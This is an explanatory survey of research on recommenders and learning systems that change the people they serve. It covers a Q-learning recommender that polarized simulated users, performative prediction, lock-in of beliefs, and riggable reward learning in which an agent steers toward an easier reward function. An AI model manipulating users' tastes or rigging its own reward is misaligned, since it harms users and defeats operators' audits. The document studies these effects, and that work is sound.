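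Ordinary learning methods passed both tests almost every time. The next experiments added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many copies of a program in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations the programs often failed, and frequent comparisons made failure more likely. The penalty and the reward were the same as before, but a copy that had cooperated in the previous round had a better score at the comparison, so it spread.

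A longer effective horizon explains part of this, but some programs failed even when the comparison came after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also picks up a correlation. A program that cooperates or defects in one round probably did the same in the round before, so its records tend to show a reward of 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting. Defecting would have earned half a point more in any given round, but the records can make the two actions look about equally good.

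To check this, they ran Q-learning without population-based training. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to. They set it to ignore future rewards completely, but in three of five runs it still ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner through separate copies of the environment. A learner that accepts a loss to make its environment easier has moved to another copy by the next round, so a competitor gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary learning. The main exception was a population of only ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

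### Simulated news readers

Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training on a simulated news recommender. At each step a user of some type arrives, the recommender chooses which topic of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and those who don't become less likely. Seeing a topic at the top always increases that type of user's interest in it. The recommender's score is how accurately it predicts clicks.

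The researchers ran twenty trials with population-based training and twenty without. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and the interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

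Context swapping worked in both small tests but did not work well here. It removes the advantage a learner gains by preparing its own users, but it doesn't stop any learner from changing users while recommending articles.

The researchers stress that they built the changes in interest and loyalty into the simulation, so the experiment can't show that real news readers change in this way. It does show that two training methods with the same goal can change the same simulated readers by different amounts, a difference that an audit of the goal alone would miss.

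### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for user tampering in a recommender closer to those in the research literature. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Its reward is 1 per click, and later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others.

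The simulation also includes a rule for polarization. When a left-wing user is shown a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the resulting probability capped at 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule loosely on studies finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, and they describe it as greatly simplified.

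The recommender has no direct information about these probabilities. It records only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked. Real recommenders have a similar limitation. If two students click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos, a recommender's records of them will be identical.

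Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning on five kinds of user, then ran it 10,000 times on each. With left-wing users it mostly followed three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them.
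3. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start.

It treated right-wing users the opposite way. It gave centrists, whom the polarization rule doesn't affect, what they already liked. The same three stages appeared with kinds of users absent from its training.

A rough calculation shows why the second stage can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average from the strong left user. Suppose each right-wing article multiplied the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1, which is an invented figure. Seven right-wing articles would then raise that chance to the limit of 0.75. Those seven would get 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 left-wing articles about 17, for a total of almost 18.

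In the actual experiment the advantage was smaller. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that their recommender earned rewards similar to those of a crude alternative, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best. They see this as grounds for more concern, because training repeatedly settled on the polarizing policy even though a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. It also means that an operator in this setting could give up deliberate polarization and lose few clicks.

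The paper infers user tampering from the pattern of recommendations, without making the comparison that its definition of tampering calls for. The inference is convincing because the recommender showed left-wing users a long run of articles they rarely click on, which is hard to explain otherwise, and it did nothing similar to centrists.

### Influence without intent

Q-learning can polarize users without any plan to do so. The program has no variable for the user's opinions and no description of polarization. After each recommendation, it adjusts its estimate for that choice towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for any choice in the situation that followed. If situations that follow right-wing articles tend to lead to many clicks, the estimates for showing right-wing articles rise, and over many runs, so do the estimates for earlier choices that lead to those situations.

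*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about real platforms and AI assistants, where a harmful pattern can develop even when the user and the system are both pursuing reasonable goals. Other experiences can weaken the feedback between what people see and what they choose next, so it doesn't always escalate. But when a user keeps choosing the same thing, earlier exposure may be part of the reason, along with an independent preference. An operator who sees the strong left user clicking on left-wing articles in the second half of the run would have difficulty telling how much each contributed.

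In 2024, Carroll and colleagues left open whether commercial recommenders have found such strategies. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, but the neural-network versions used at industrial scale lack that guarantee. The users in their study also had only three tastes, which changed only in response to recommendations. With millions of items and tastes that shift for many other reasons, the reward for changing someone's tastes may be too weak to detect in training.

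### Simulated users and shoppers in 2026

Newer experiments use language models to make the simulated people less crude. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) studies recommenders in a closed loop, where simulated users choose from what the recommender shows them over repeated cycles. A language model plays each user, starting from a profile based on a real person's history. It keeps a memory of recent and older choices, and periodically reviews them and updates the profile. The model's predictions of how a person would change replace a fixed rule such as "opposing articles polarize". They are more flexible than a rule, but they are still assumptions and need to be checked against real people.

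*Beyond expert users* (2026) tests frontier language models as shopping assistants for people who don't yet know what they want. The simulated shopper starts without opinions on some features of a product and forms them during the conversation. At the end the shopper picks an item, and the assistant succeeds if it matches a target fixed in advance. The models failed to help shoppers develop their preferences, even though the simulated shoppers never forgot or revised an opinion, which made the task easier than it would be with real shoppers.

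To score well, the assistant in this test has to influence the shopper, but making the shopper easier to please doesn't raise its score, because the target stays the same. If a developer instead scored the same conversations by asking shoppers whether they liked what they bought, making them easier to please could raise the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which models became more persuasive when developers rewarded them directly for convincing the user.

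## Retraining on people the system has already changed

Influence can also build up when training doesn't connect today's recommendation with next month's score. Many operators fit a model to recent data, deploy it, and fit it again a few weeks later. Each fit uses only data on past behavior, so it gives the model no incentive to plan ahead, but the previous version of the model has already changed some of the people in that data.

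### The retraining loop

In each round, the operator deploys a model, which changes some of the people it serves. The operator then collects data on the changed population and fits the next model to that data.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as a self-fulfilling prophecy does.

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication, assuming only that the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If both range from 0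 to 1, plotting the outcome against the forecast gives a continuous curve from the left edge of the graph to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues carried the idea over to models fitted to data. Write m for a model and D(m) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. They call D the distribution map. If ℓ(z; m) is the loss of model m on a data point z, the performative risk of m is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

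PR(m) = E_{z∼D(m)} [ ℓ(z; m) ]

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An operator can check for stability by comparing the model with others on the data already collected, but checking for optimality would require knowing what data each of the other models would have produced.

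### From 20% to 40% in the reading app

Suppose the reading app forecasts the share x of its users who like sensational articles, and then makes that share of everyone's selection sensational. Afterwards it asks every user whether they like such articles. Without any exposure 20% would say yes, and exposure raises the share to

0.2 + 0.5x

The operator starts with a forecast of x = 0.2, which is correct for people the app hasn't influenced. The app makes a fifth of its selections sensational, and 30% of users now say yes. Refitting the model raises the forecast to 0.3, and the next survey finds 35%. Further rounds give 0.375 and 0.3875. The forecast converges to 0.4, where retraining no longer changes it because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

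The forecast is now exactly right, so an auditor who compared it with users' honest answers would find no error. Without the app, though, only half as many people would have liked these articles. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point do not refute the model.

Newcomers might expose the difference. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how much an operator can learn about potential users from existing ones when predictions affect both. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. The reading app has a milder version of this problem. If its operator used the 40% figure to predict how many newcomers would like sensational articles on their first day, the prediction would be double the correct figure of 20%.

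### When retraining converges

Each refit halved the distance to 0.4, because raising the forecast by some amount raises the share of yes answers by half that amount. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The strong convexity γ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. When the loss curves sharply, a small shift in the data barely moves the best fit, but when sensitivity is high, each new model can shift the data a lot.

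Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the reading app, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, which gives the factor of one half.

If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, any forecast below ½ makes the outcome 1 and any other forecast makes it 0. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Something similar could happen to a traffic app that sends every driver to whichever road was empty yesterday. A later paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), widens the conditions for stability by deriving it from low regret, meaning that a learner does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data.

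The theorem also assumes complete data. A bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on those cases can misdirect the process and undermine the guarantee of convergence. The reading app surveys everyone, but a recommender that learns from clicks gets no data about items it never shows.

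The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so if the app stopped showing sensational articles, the share of people who like them would be back at 20% by the next survey. Acquired tastes may last much longer. Researchers have extended the theory to populations that respond gradually, but an operator can't use the simple example to estimate how long it would take to undo the change.

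### A wrong forecast with a better score

Now suppose a more capable optimizer knows how its forecasts affect people and minimizes performative risk directly. If a share p of users say yes, the expected squared error of a forecast x on their individual answers is

p(1 − p) + (p − x)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the answers are, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true share. With p = 0.2 + 0.5x, the sum simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1x.

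| Forecast x | Share who say yes | Unpredictability | Error in the forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The optimizer therefore chooses x = 0, a forecast that nobody likes sensational articles. A fifth of the users do like them and now get none. The optimizer selects this wrong forecast because it scores better than the correct one, since people who agree with each other are easier to predict.

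In this case, the optimizer that accounts for its influence leaves users' tastes at the baseline, while ordinary retraining doubles the share who like sensational articles. But such an optimizer can also change tastes more than retraining does. If 30% of unexposed users liked these articles, ten points more than in this case, retraining would settle at 0.6. The optimizer's expected loss would be 0.3 − 0.1x, so it would choose x = 1 and show only sensational articles, and 80% of users would come to like them.

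Changing the scoring rule wouldn't remove the problem. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts do affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is generally not one that comes true, whichever strictly proper rule the operator uses. For yes-or-no events, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds an exception at a probability of exactly 0.5. The same exception appears in the reading app example. If 25% of unexposed users liked sensational articles, the stable forecast would be 0.5 and every forecast would have the same expected loss.

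Retraining wouldn't lead to the forecast of 0, because its loss on the data collected at x = 0.4 is 0.40, higher than the current 0.24. The loss falls to 0.20 only after deployment, when the share of yes answers has dropped to 20%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for the improvement a model achieves on existing data and "steering" for the further change that comes from moving people. Here learning makes the loss 0.16 worse and steering makes it 0.20 better. An operator who tried both versions on separate groups of users and kept the more accurate one would choose the forecast of 0 without intending to steer anyone.

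This matters less when influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together if the sensitivity is small compared with the curvature of the loss. In the reading app, though, their bound allows a gap of 0.5, half the possible range.

### Working out the original share

The stable forecast of 0.4 isn't enough to tell how much the app has changed people. An original share of 0.2 with a feedback strength of 0.5 would produce it, but so would an original share of 0.4 with no feedback, or 0.04 with a feedback strength of 0.9.

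*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the forecasts made before settling contain more information than the settled forecast. In a model that includes the reading app as a special case, three consecutive forecasts are enough to calculate the feedback strength and the original share. The app's first three were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The second step was half as large as the first, so the feedback strength is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, and the original share is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Once the forecast has settled, both steps are zero and this calculation is impossible.

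It also requires that nothing else changes. If an election had made sensational articles more popular between the surveys, the ratio would mix that change with the app's effect. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues separate the two by experiment in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). They replace some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverse the pattern at regular intervals, and check whether the data change with it. Their method usually detected strong feedback in artificial data, but it also reported feedback in up to 20% of runs that had none. For the reading app, this would mean deliberately varying the number of sensational articles, so some users would get selections the operator believes are worse.

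### Loops that amplify, settle or die out

Suppose the share who like a topic is a + bx, where a is the original share and b the feedback strength. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point a / (1 − b) by b:

- With b = 0, the first refit gives the original share, and the loop has no effect.
- With b between 0 and 1, the forecast settles above the original share. A strength of 0.5 doubles the share, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.
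- With b between −1 and 0, exposure puts people off, and the forecast swings above and below the stable point by smaller and smaller amounts.
- With b = −1 it alternates forever, and below −1 the swings widen.
- With b at 1 or above, the forecast keeps growing until it reaches a limit. If a = 0.1 and b = 1.2, it goes from 0.1 to 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.99, and the next refit takes it to 1.

A feedback loop that settles can still reverse the order of people's tastes. If 30% of unexposed users like science and the feedback strength is 0.2, the forecast for science settles at 37.5%. If 20% of them like sensational articles and the feedback strength is 0.5, the forecast for those articles settles at 40%, overtaking science.

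*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies loops that don't settle. It represents a user's interest in an item as a number with no upper or lower limit, where a very high number means the user is almost certain to click. A loop is weakly degenerate if the user's interests move further from where they started than any fixed limit, even if they sometimes come back, and strongly degenerate if they eventually stay beyond any such limit. Interests that drift at random, with no pull in either direction, meet the weak definition, so weak degeneracy alone doesn't show that a recommender is reinforcing anything.

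In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, users' interests degenerated faster when the recommender modeled them accurately, because it kept showing users what they already liked most. This is awkward for operators, who would normally regard better accuracy as an improvement. Showing some items at random slowed the degeneration, as did steadily adding new items to the pool.

Another way to control a strong loop is regularization, a penalty that pulls forecasts towards zero. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty makes retraining settle, however strong the positive feedback is. In the runaway example above, a penalty that halves every forecast would stop the forecast's growth at 0.125. The share who like the articles would then be 0.25, twice the forecast, so the operator would have to accept visibly wrong forecasts to prevent the runaway.

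Generative models can degenerate in the same way. In a model by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, a system produces several candidates, users pick one, and the operator trains the next version on the picks. Suppose the system produces pictures in style A 60% of the time and style B otherwise, and users choose A 60% of the time when they see one of each. With two candidates at a time, the share of A among the picks is

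0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.648

After another round it is 0.69. Wei and colleagues add that users' preferences drift towards whatever the system produces. A less popular style can then win if the system produces enough of it at the start, whereas the style people like best wins when preferences are fixed.

If the operator trains only on users' picks, any single output that starts with a large enough advantage eventually takes over, and users' preferences align with it. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. If the operator mixes in enough data from a fixed outside source in every round, the system instead reaches the same mixture from any starting point. That mixture depends on the outside source, so whoever chooses the source strongly influences what people end up liking.

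### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to beliefs. They suggest that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn them again. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade.

In one mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, whose estimate combines everyone's. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate partly reflects their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, the AI learns from their updated estimates, and they count the evidence again when they next consult it.

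Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user, λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, and n the number of users. A trust of 0.2 means giving someone's evidence a fifth of its stated weight. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by n × λ₁ × λ₂, and the outcome depends on whether this factor is above or below 1. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 on both sides, the factor is 4, so old evidence soon outweighs any new measurement a user could make, and the group becomes certain of whatever value its early errors led to. With a trust of 0.05 on both sides, the factor is 0.25, so repeated evidence fades and the group finds the true value.

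A system with millions of users may still not exceed the threshold, because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversation between users.

They then simulated the process in words. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both the authority and the 100 people who consulted it, whose opinions were taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the authority read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the people updated their views. On all four topics, opinions lost diversity and ended near one extreme or the other. Some of the convergence may come from the model's own tendencies, since it played every part, and the researchers also told it how far to trust the authority. The simulation involved no retraining, because the authority only read the current opinions.

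Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a free website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree of related topics. Their main measure of diversity is high if two randomly chosen concepts are usually far apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

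On these concepts, diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the website switched to a new version of a model, the main measure of diversity turned downwards, at all three switches that could be studied. Most background causes change gradually, so a sudden bend on those dates suggests that the new version contributed. Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results, especially for the last GPT-3.5 switch.

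A further test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, activity level and time. New model versions were associated with lower diversity in all six variants of the test, but the association was statistically significant in only two. The result for the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07).

There are several other explanations. A new version may attract more messages about certain tasks because it is better at them. People may move some of their work between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or to another company's model, although the researchers point out that competitors' releases didn't coincide with the switches. Something unrelated may have changed around the same dates. And the concepts in someone's messages show what the person asks about, which can narrow while their opinions stay as varied as before.

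Even if the new versions caused the drops, that would establish only half of the loop. OpenAI changes many things between versions, and the data can't show that a new version reduced diversity because it had learned from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They recommend randomized experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

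Simulations suggest that retraining a shared model could add to a loss of linguistic diversity that occurs even without retraining. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), 100 simulated authors write with help from a shared model. The diversity of their language falls and then levels off, and it levels off lower if the model is also repeatedly updated. Whether real people keep bringing in enough new variation to counteract this is still an open question, according to *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), and answering it will take studies that follow people and models over time.

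### Users who sort themselves between models

The Lock-in Hypothesis predicts that people will become more alike. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that would instead produce separate camps. If people on the left and right choose different AI models, and each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models move apart politically. This gives people a stronger reason to choose the model closer to their own views.

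Some evidence suggests that people already sort themselves this way. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when correct answers earned them money. Overall, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before.

Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy on feedback from the reverse. They based the feedback on real survey results. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies answered 12% to 41% of the questions differently, depending on the model family. Some of this could be random variation in training, since the researchers didn't train two copies on the same audience. But the differences went in the expected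 political direction on average in all five runs for each of three model families.

The last part of the study is a simulation with 5,000 users and four AI models. Users hold fixed positions on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), in two groups centred on −0.4 and 0.4. The AI models start close to the middle. At each step, users tend to choose a nearby AI model, and each AI model at position z then moves according to

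new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average feedback from the system's current users, η is how strongly the system responds to them, and λ is a pull back towards the middle. The parameter α sets how much political closeness affects users' choices.

Small differences between models don't always grow. By a rough calculation, an AI model that starts a small distance d to the right of the others attracts users who are on average about 0.4αd further right. The gap grows if 0.4αη is larger than η + λ. With the study's standard values of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, α must be above about 3. The human experiment suggests a value between 1 and 4, depending on how large the political differences between models seem to users, so real markets could fall on either side of this threshold. Raising λ to 0.05 raises the threshold to about 5.

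In the simulation, with α set to 4, the AI models moved apart and mostly kept their original order from left to right. Shuffling the feedback between models, or giving every model the average feedback of all users, almost eliminated the separation. Pooling feedback also worked with two copies of a real language model, whose disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8% of questions as the share of pooled feedback rose from none to all. A single company could pool its feedback fairly easily, but competing companies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to decide whose views count towards the average.

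No one has tested whether users notice the differences this kind of training produces and choose between models because of them. The 90/10 audiences, which the researchers describe as a stress test, are also far more one-sided than the experiment suggests real audiences are.

Users' positions are fixed in the simulation, so no one's standard changes. Each AI model ends up with an approving audience because the people who would have disapproved are rating a different model. This resembles the reading app that raised its score by driving users away, except that here dissatisfied users can switch to another model.

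## When no result can count as failure

An audit that compares the reading app's settled forecast with its users' answers reveals no error, even though the app has changed those users' tastes. If a system had enough power over its users' tastes, such an audit might find nothing wrong no matter what the system did.

### Success under a particular evaluation

An objective is unfalsifiable if, under the evaluation actually used, every result the system can bring about and sustain counts as success. Write X for the set of those results and V for the evaluation, a rule that turns the record of a result into a verdict. The objective is unfalsifiable under V if

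V(x) = success for every x in X

A result includes both what the system provides and what people have come to want. The word "sustain" excludes temporary dips, such as a bad first month before users come to enjoy celebrity stories.

Suppose the operator of the reading app counts it as a failure if fewer than 60% of users say yes three months after a change in the selection. The app can keep up three kinds of selection, with these invented results:

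| What the app mostly sends | Yes on the first day | Yes after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 62% | 80% |
| Celebrity stories | 35% | 82% |
| Tax law | 10% | 70% |

All three pass, so under this evaluation the objective is unfalsifiable. If the operator applied the 60% mark to first-day answers instead, two of the three would fail. The app and its users are the same in both cases, so whether an objective is unfalsifiable depends on how someone checks it.

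### Three grades

An objective can also escape failure in weaker ways.

In the mildest case, failure is possible but unlikely to be recorded. Suppose the operator questions only the people who open the app that evening. If 450 of 500 contented users open it, but only 100 of 500 discontented users do, the operator records 450 yes answers out of 550, or 82%. Asking all 1,000 users would give 50%, which is a failure, so better sampling is enough to expose the problem.

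In the middle grade, failure would show only if the system took actions it avoids. Suppose users who haven't seen a long investigation for a year are content with short items. A week of investigations would remind them what they were missing, and after that only half would say yes to the short items. If training has led the app to avoid sending investigations, surveying more people won't reveal the problem, so the operator has to override the app and send some investigations.

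In the strictest grade, as in the table, no sustainable result counts as failure. Surveying more people doesn't change the verdict, and neither does overriding the app, because after three months users approve of the operator's choice too. The operator can get a different verdict only by changing the evaluation, for instance by surveying people the app has never influenced.

### Theories that always fit

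The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosophy of science. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudoscience, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had not seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. The earlier cases might have been no sounder than this one, because Adler may have interpreted each of them through his theory and then counted it as support for the theory.

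Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight by a definite amount, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, and that testers must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. The operator of the reading app is in Adler's position if no pattern of answers would have counted against the app, because each new yes then adds to the total without testing anything.

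In a footnote to the lecture, Popper asked how far analysts' expectations influence what their patients report. He called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". Freud did not object to the claim that most of the dreams useful in an analysis came from the analyst's suggestion, and he held that this did not make the results less reliable. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, quotes the psychoanalyst Judd Marmor, who observed in 1962 that patients of each school produced the data that supported their own analyst's theory. If so, the analysts read their evidence correctly but had helped to create it.

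In chapters based on papers written with Johan Braeckman, Boudry distinguishes two ways a belief can be protected from evidence. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside, while an epistemic defense mechanism is built into the belief system. For example, if people judge whether a healing ritual was performed properly by whether the patient recovered, no properly performed ritual can fail. An operator who dismisses complaints as grumbling by people who dislike change is using an immunizing strategy. Scoring an app only by the users it has changed is more like a defense mechanism.

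Boudry argues that belief systems that happen to withstand contrary evidence outlast those that don't, so the ones we see are resilient even if nobody designed them to be. Similarly, an operator who keeps whichever version of an app gets the most approval could end up with one that withstands bad results, without anyone having planned it.

The analogy has limits, because an objective such as "Maximize the share of users who say yes" is an instruction, not a theory, and no observation can refute an instruction. Observations can still refute the operator's claims about the app, such as that it serves its users better than it did last year, so the operator can test such a claim with a new evaluation and leave the objective as it is.

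The app's forecasts are also specific. Popper complained that Adler's theory could explain equally well a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. By contrast, a forecast that 80% of users will say yes tomorrow rules out most of what could happen. It keeps coming true because the users have changed, not because anyone has stretched the meaning of "yes".

Constant success is a weakness in a theory or an objective only if no result could have counted as failure. A water company that never delivers unsafe water meets its objective every day, but its laboratory could have found contamination on any of those days.

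### Two explanations of a rise from 60% to 80%

Suppose a reading app sends everyone science stories. At the start, 600 users like only science and 400 like only celebrity stories. The number of users who say yes then rises by 20 a month, from 600 to 800 over ten months.

One explanation is better articles and unchanged tastes. Each month the app identifies 20 of the celebrity fans and starts sending them celebrity stories, so they begin to say yes. The other explanation is changed tastes. The app goes on sending everyone science, and each month 20 of the celebrity fans come to like it. Both predict the same series:

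600, 620, 640, …, 800

Whether the articles improved or the users' tastes changed, 200 people switch from no to yes at a rate of 20 a month, so individual users' answers don't help distinguish the two explanations. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two explanations doesn't change the odds between them. An operator who thought better articles were three times as likely as changed tastes before seeing the answers should still think so afterwards. More users or a longer series of the same kind wouldn't help. The answers also fit a mixture of the two, such as 150 people getting better articles and 50 changing their tastes.

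Other records might show which explanation is right. Here the operator could check what the app sent, because only one explanation has it sending celebrity stories. But suppose the logs show that 200 users moved to celebrity stories and said no for a few weeks before they started saying yes. The app may have taken those weeks to identify which celebrities they already cared about, or the users may have started caring during that time.

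A randomized experiment that measures only approval can't show whether a new version serves users' preferences better or changes them. If half the users keep the old version and stay at 60% approval while the other half get the new one and reach 80%, the new version caused the rise, but it could be for either reason. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment on recommendations at Netflix, examines how much people watch separately from how well the titles they play match them, which is more informative than a single total. Still, if researchers judge the match by how viewers respond, viewers whose tastes have moved towards the titles will also appear well matched.

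Reactions can reveal more with a good enough model of how tastes change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes biased assimilation, in which people are drawn towards content they already like and pushed away from content they don't. It gives conditions under which an observer can infer a person's initial preferences from their reactions, even though each recommendation changes those preferences. Hardt's calculation from three successive forecasts works for a similar reason. In both cases, the extra information comes from the assumed rule of change and the record of what the system did. If the rule is wrong, the inferred initial preferences may be wrong too.

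### Learning a reward function from one's own history

The two explanations concern what an operator can find out. The optimizer has a related problem if it is still learning what people want while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem formally.

An agent takes actions and receives observations, which together form a history h. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function R once the history is complete:

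P(R | h)

The agent is then scored by whichever function it has learned. A policy π is worth

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

The history appears twice in the last part of this formula, because it determines both how much reward each function gives and which function counts. An agent can therefore raise V by doing well under a given reward function or by steering itself towards one that is easier to satisfy.

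Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child adopts a reward function that gives a reward of 10 if the parent says "banker", or one that gives a reward of 1 if the parent says "doctor". The child asks only one parent and treats the answer as final. The kind of learning process depends on what the parents would say.

If they are sure to agree with each other, the process is uninfluenceable. The right answer is a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it. In general, a learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) links each possible environment μ to reward functions, and

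P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history then affects the answer only by providing evidence about which environment the agent is in.

If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. A learning process is riggable if the average reward function it ends up with,

Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

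depends on the policy π. The reading app's process is riggable if it learns what to serve from the nightly answers and its selections change those answers on average.

Carroll and colleagues use a similar term, reward-uninfluenceable, for a setting in which every policy leaves the person's standard on its baseline path. Their term describes people whom the system cannot change, while Armstrong and colleagues' property describes how the system learns. If the operator fixed each user's profile from a questionnaire completed before the first day, the app would have an uninfluenceable learning process however much its articles later changed the user.

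### Taking 9 over 1

Suppose we now subtract 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child who asks her gets 10 − 1 = 9, and the child who asks the father gets 1, so an agent that maximizes V asks the mother.

Asking the mother is worse than asking the father under both reward functions. Under the banker function, asking the father would have scored 10 and asking the mother 9. Under the doctor function, the scores would have been 1 and 0. Armstrong and colleagues say an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it chooses a policy that is sure to do worse than another under every reward function it might learn. Here the agent would accept any penalty below 9 points to get the mother's answer.

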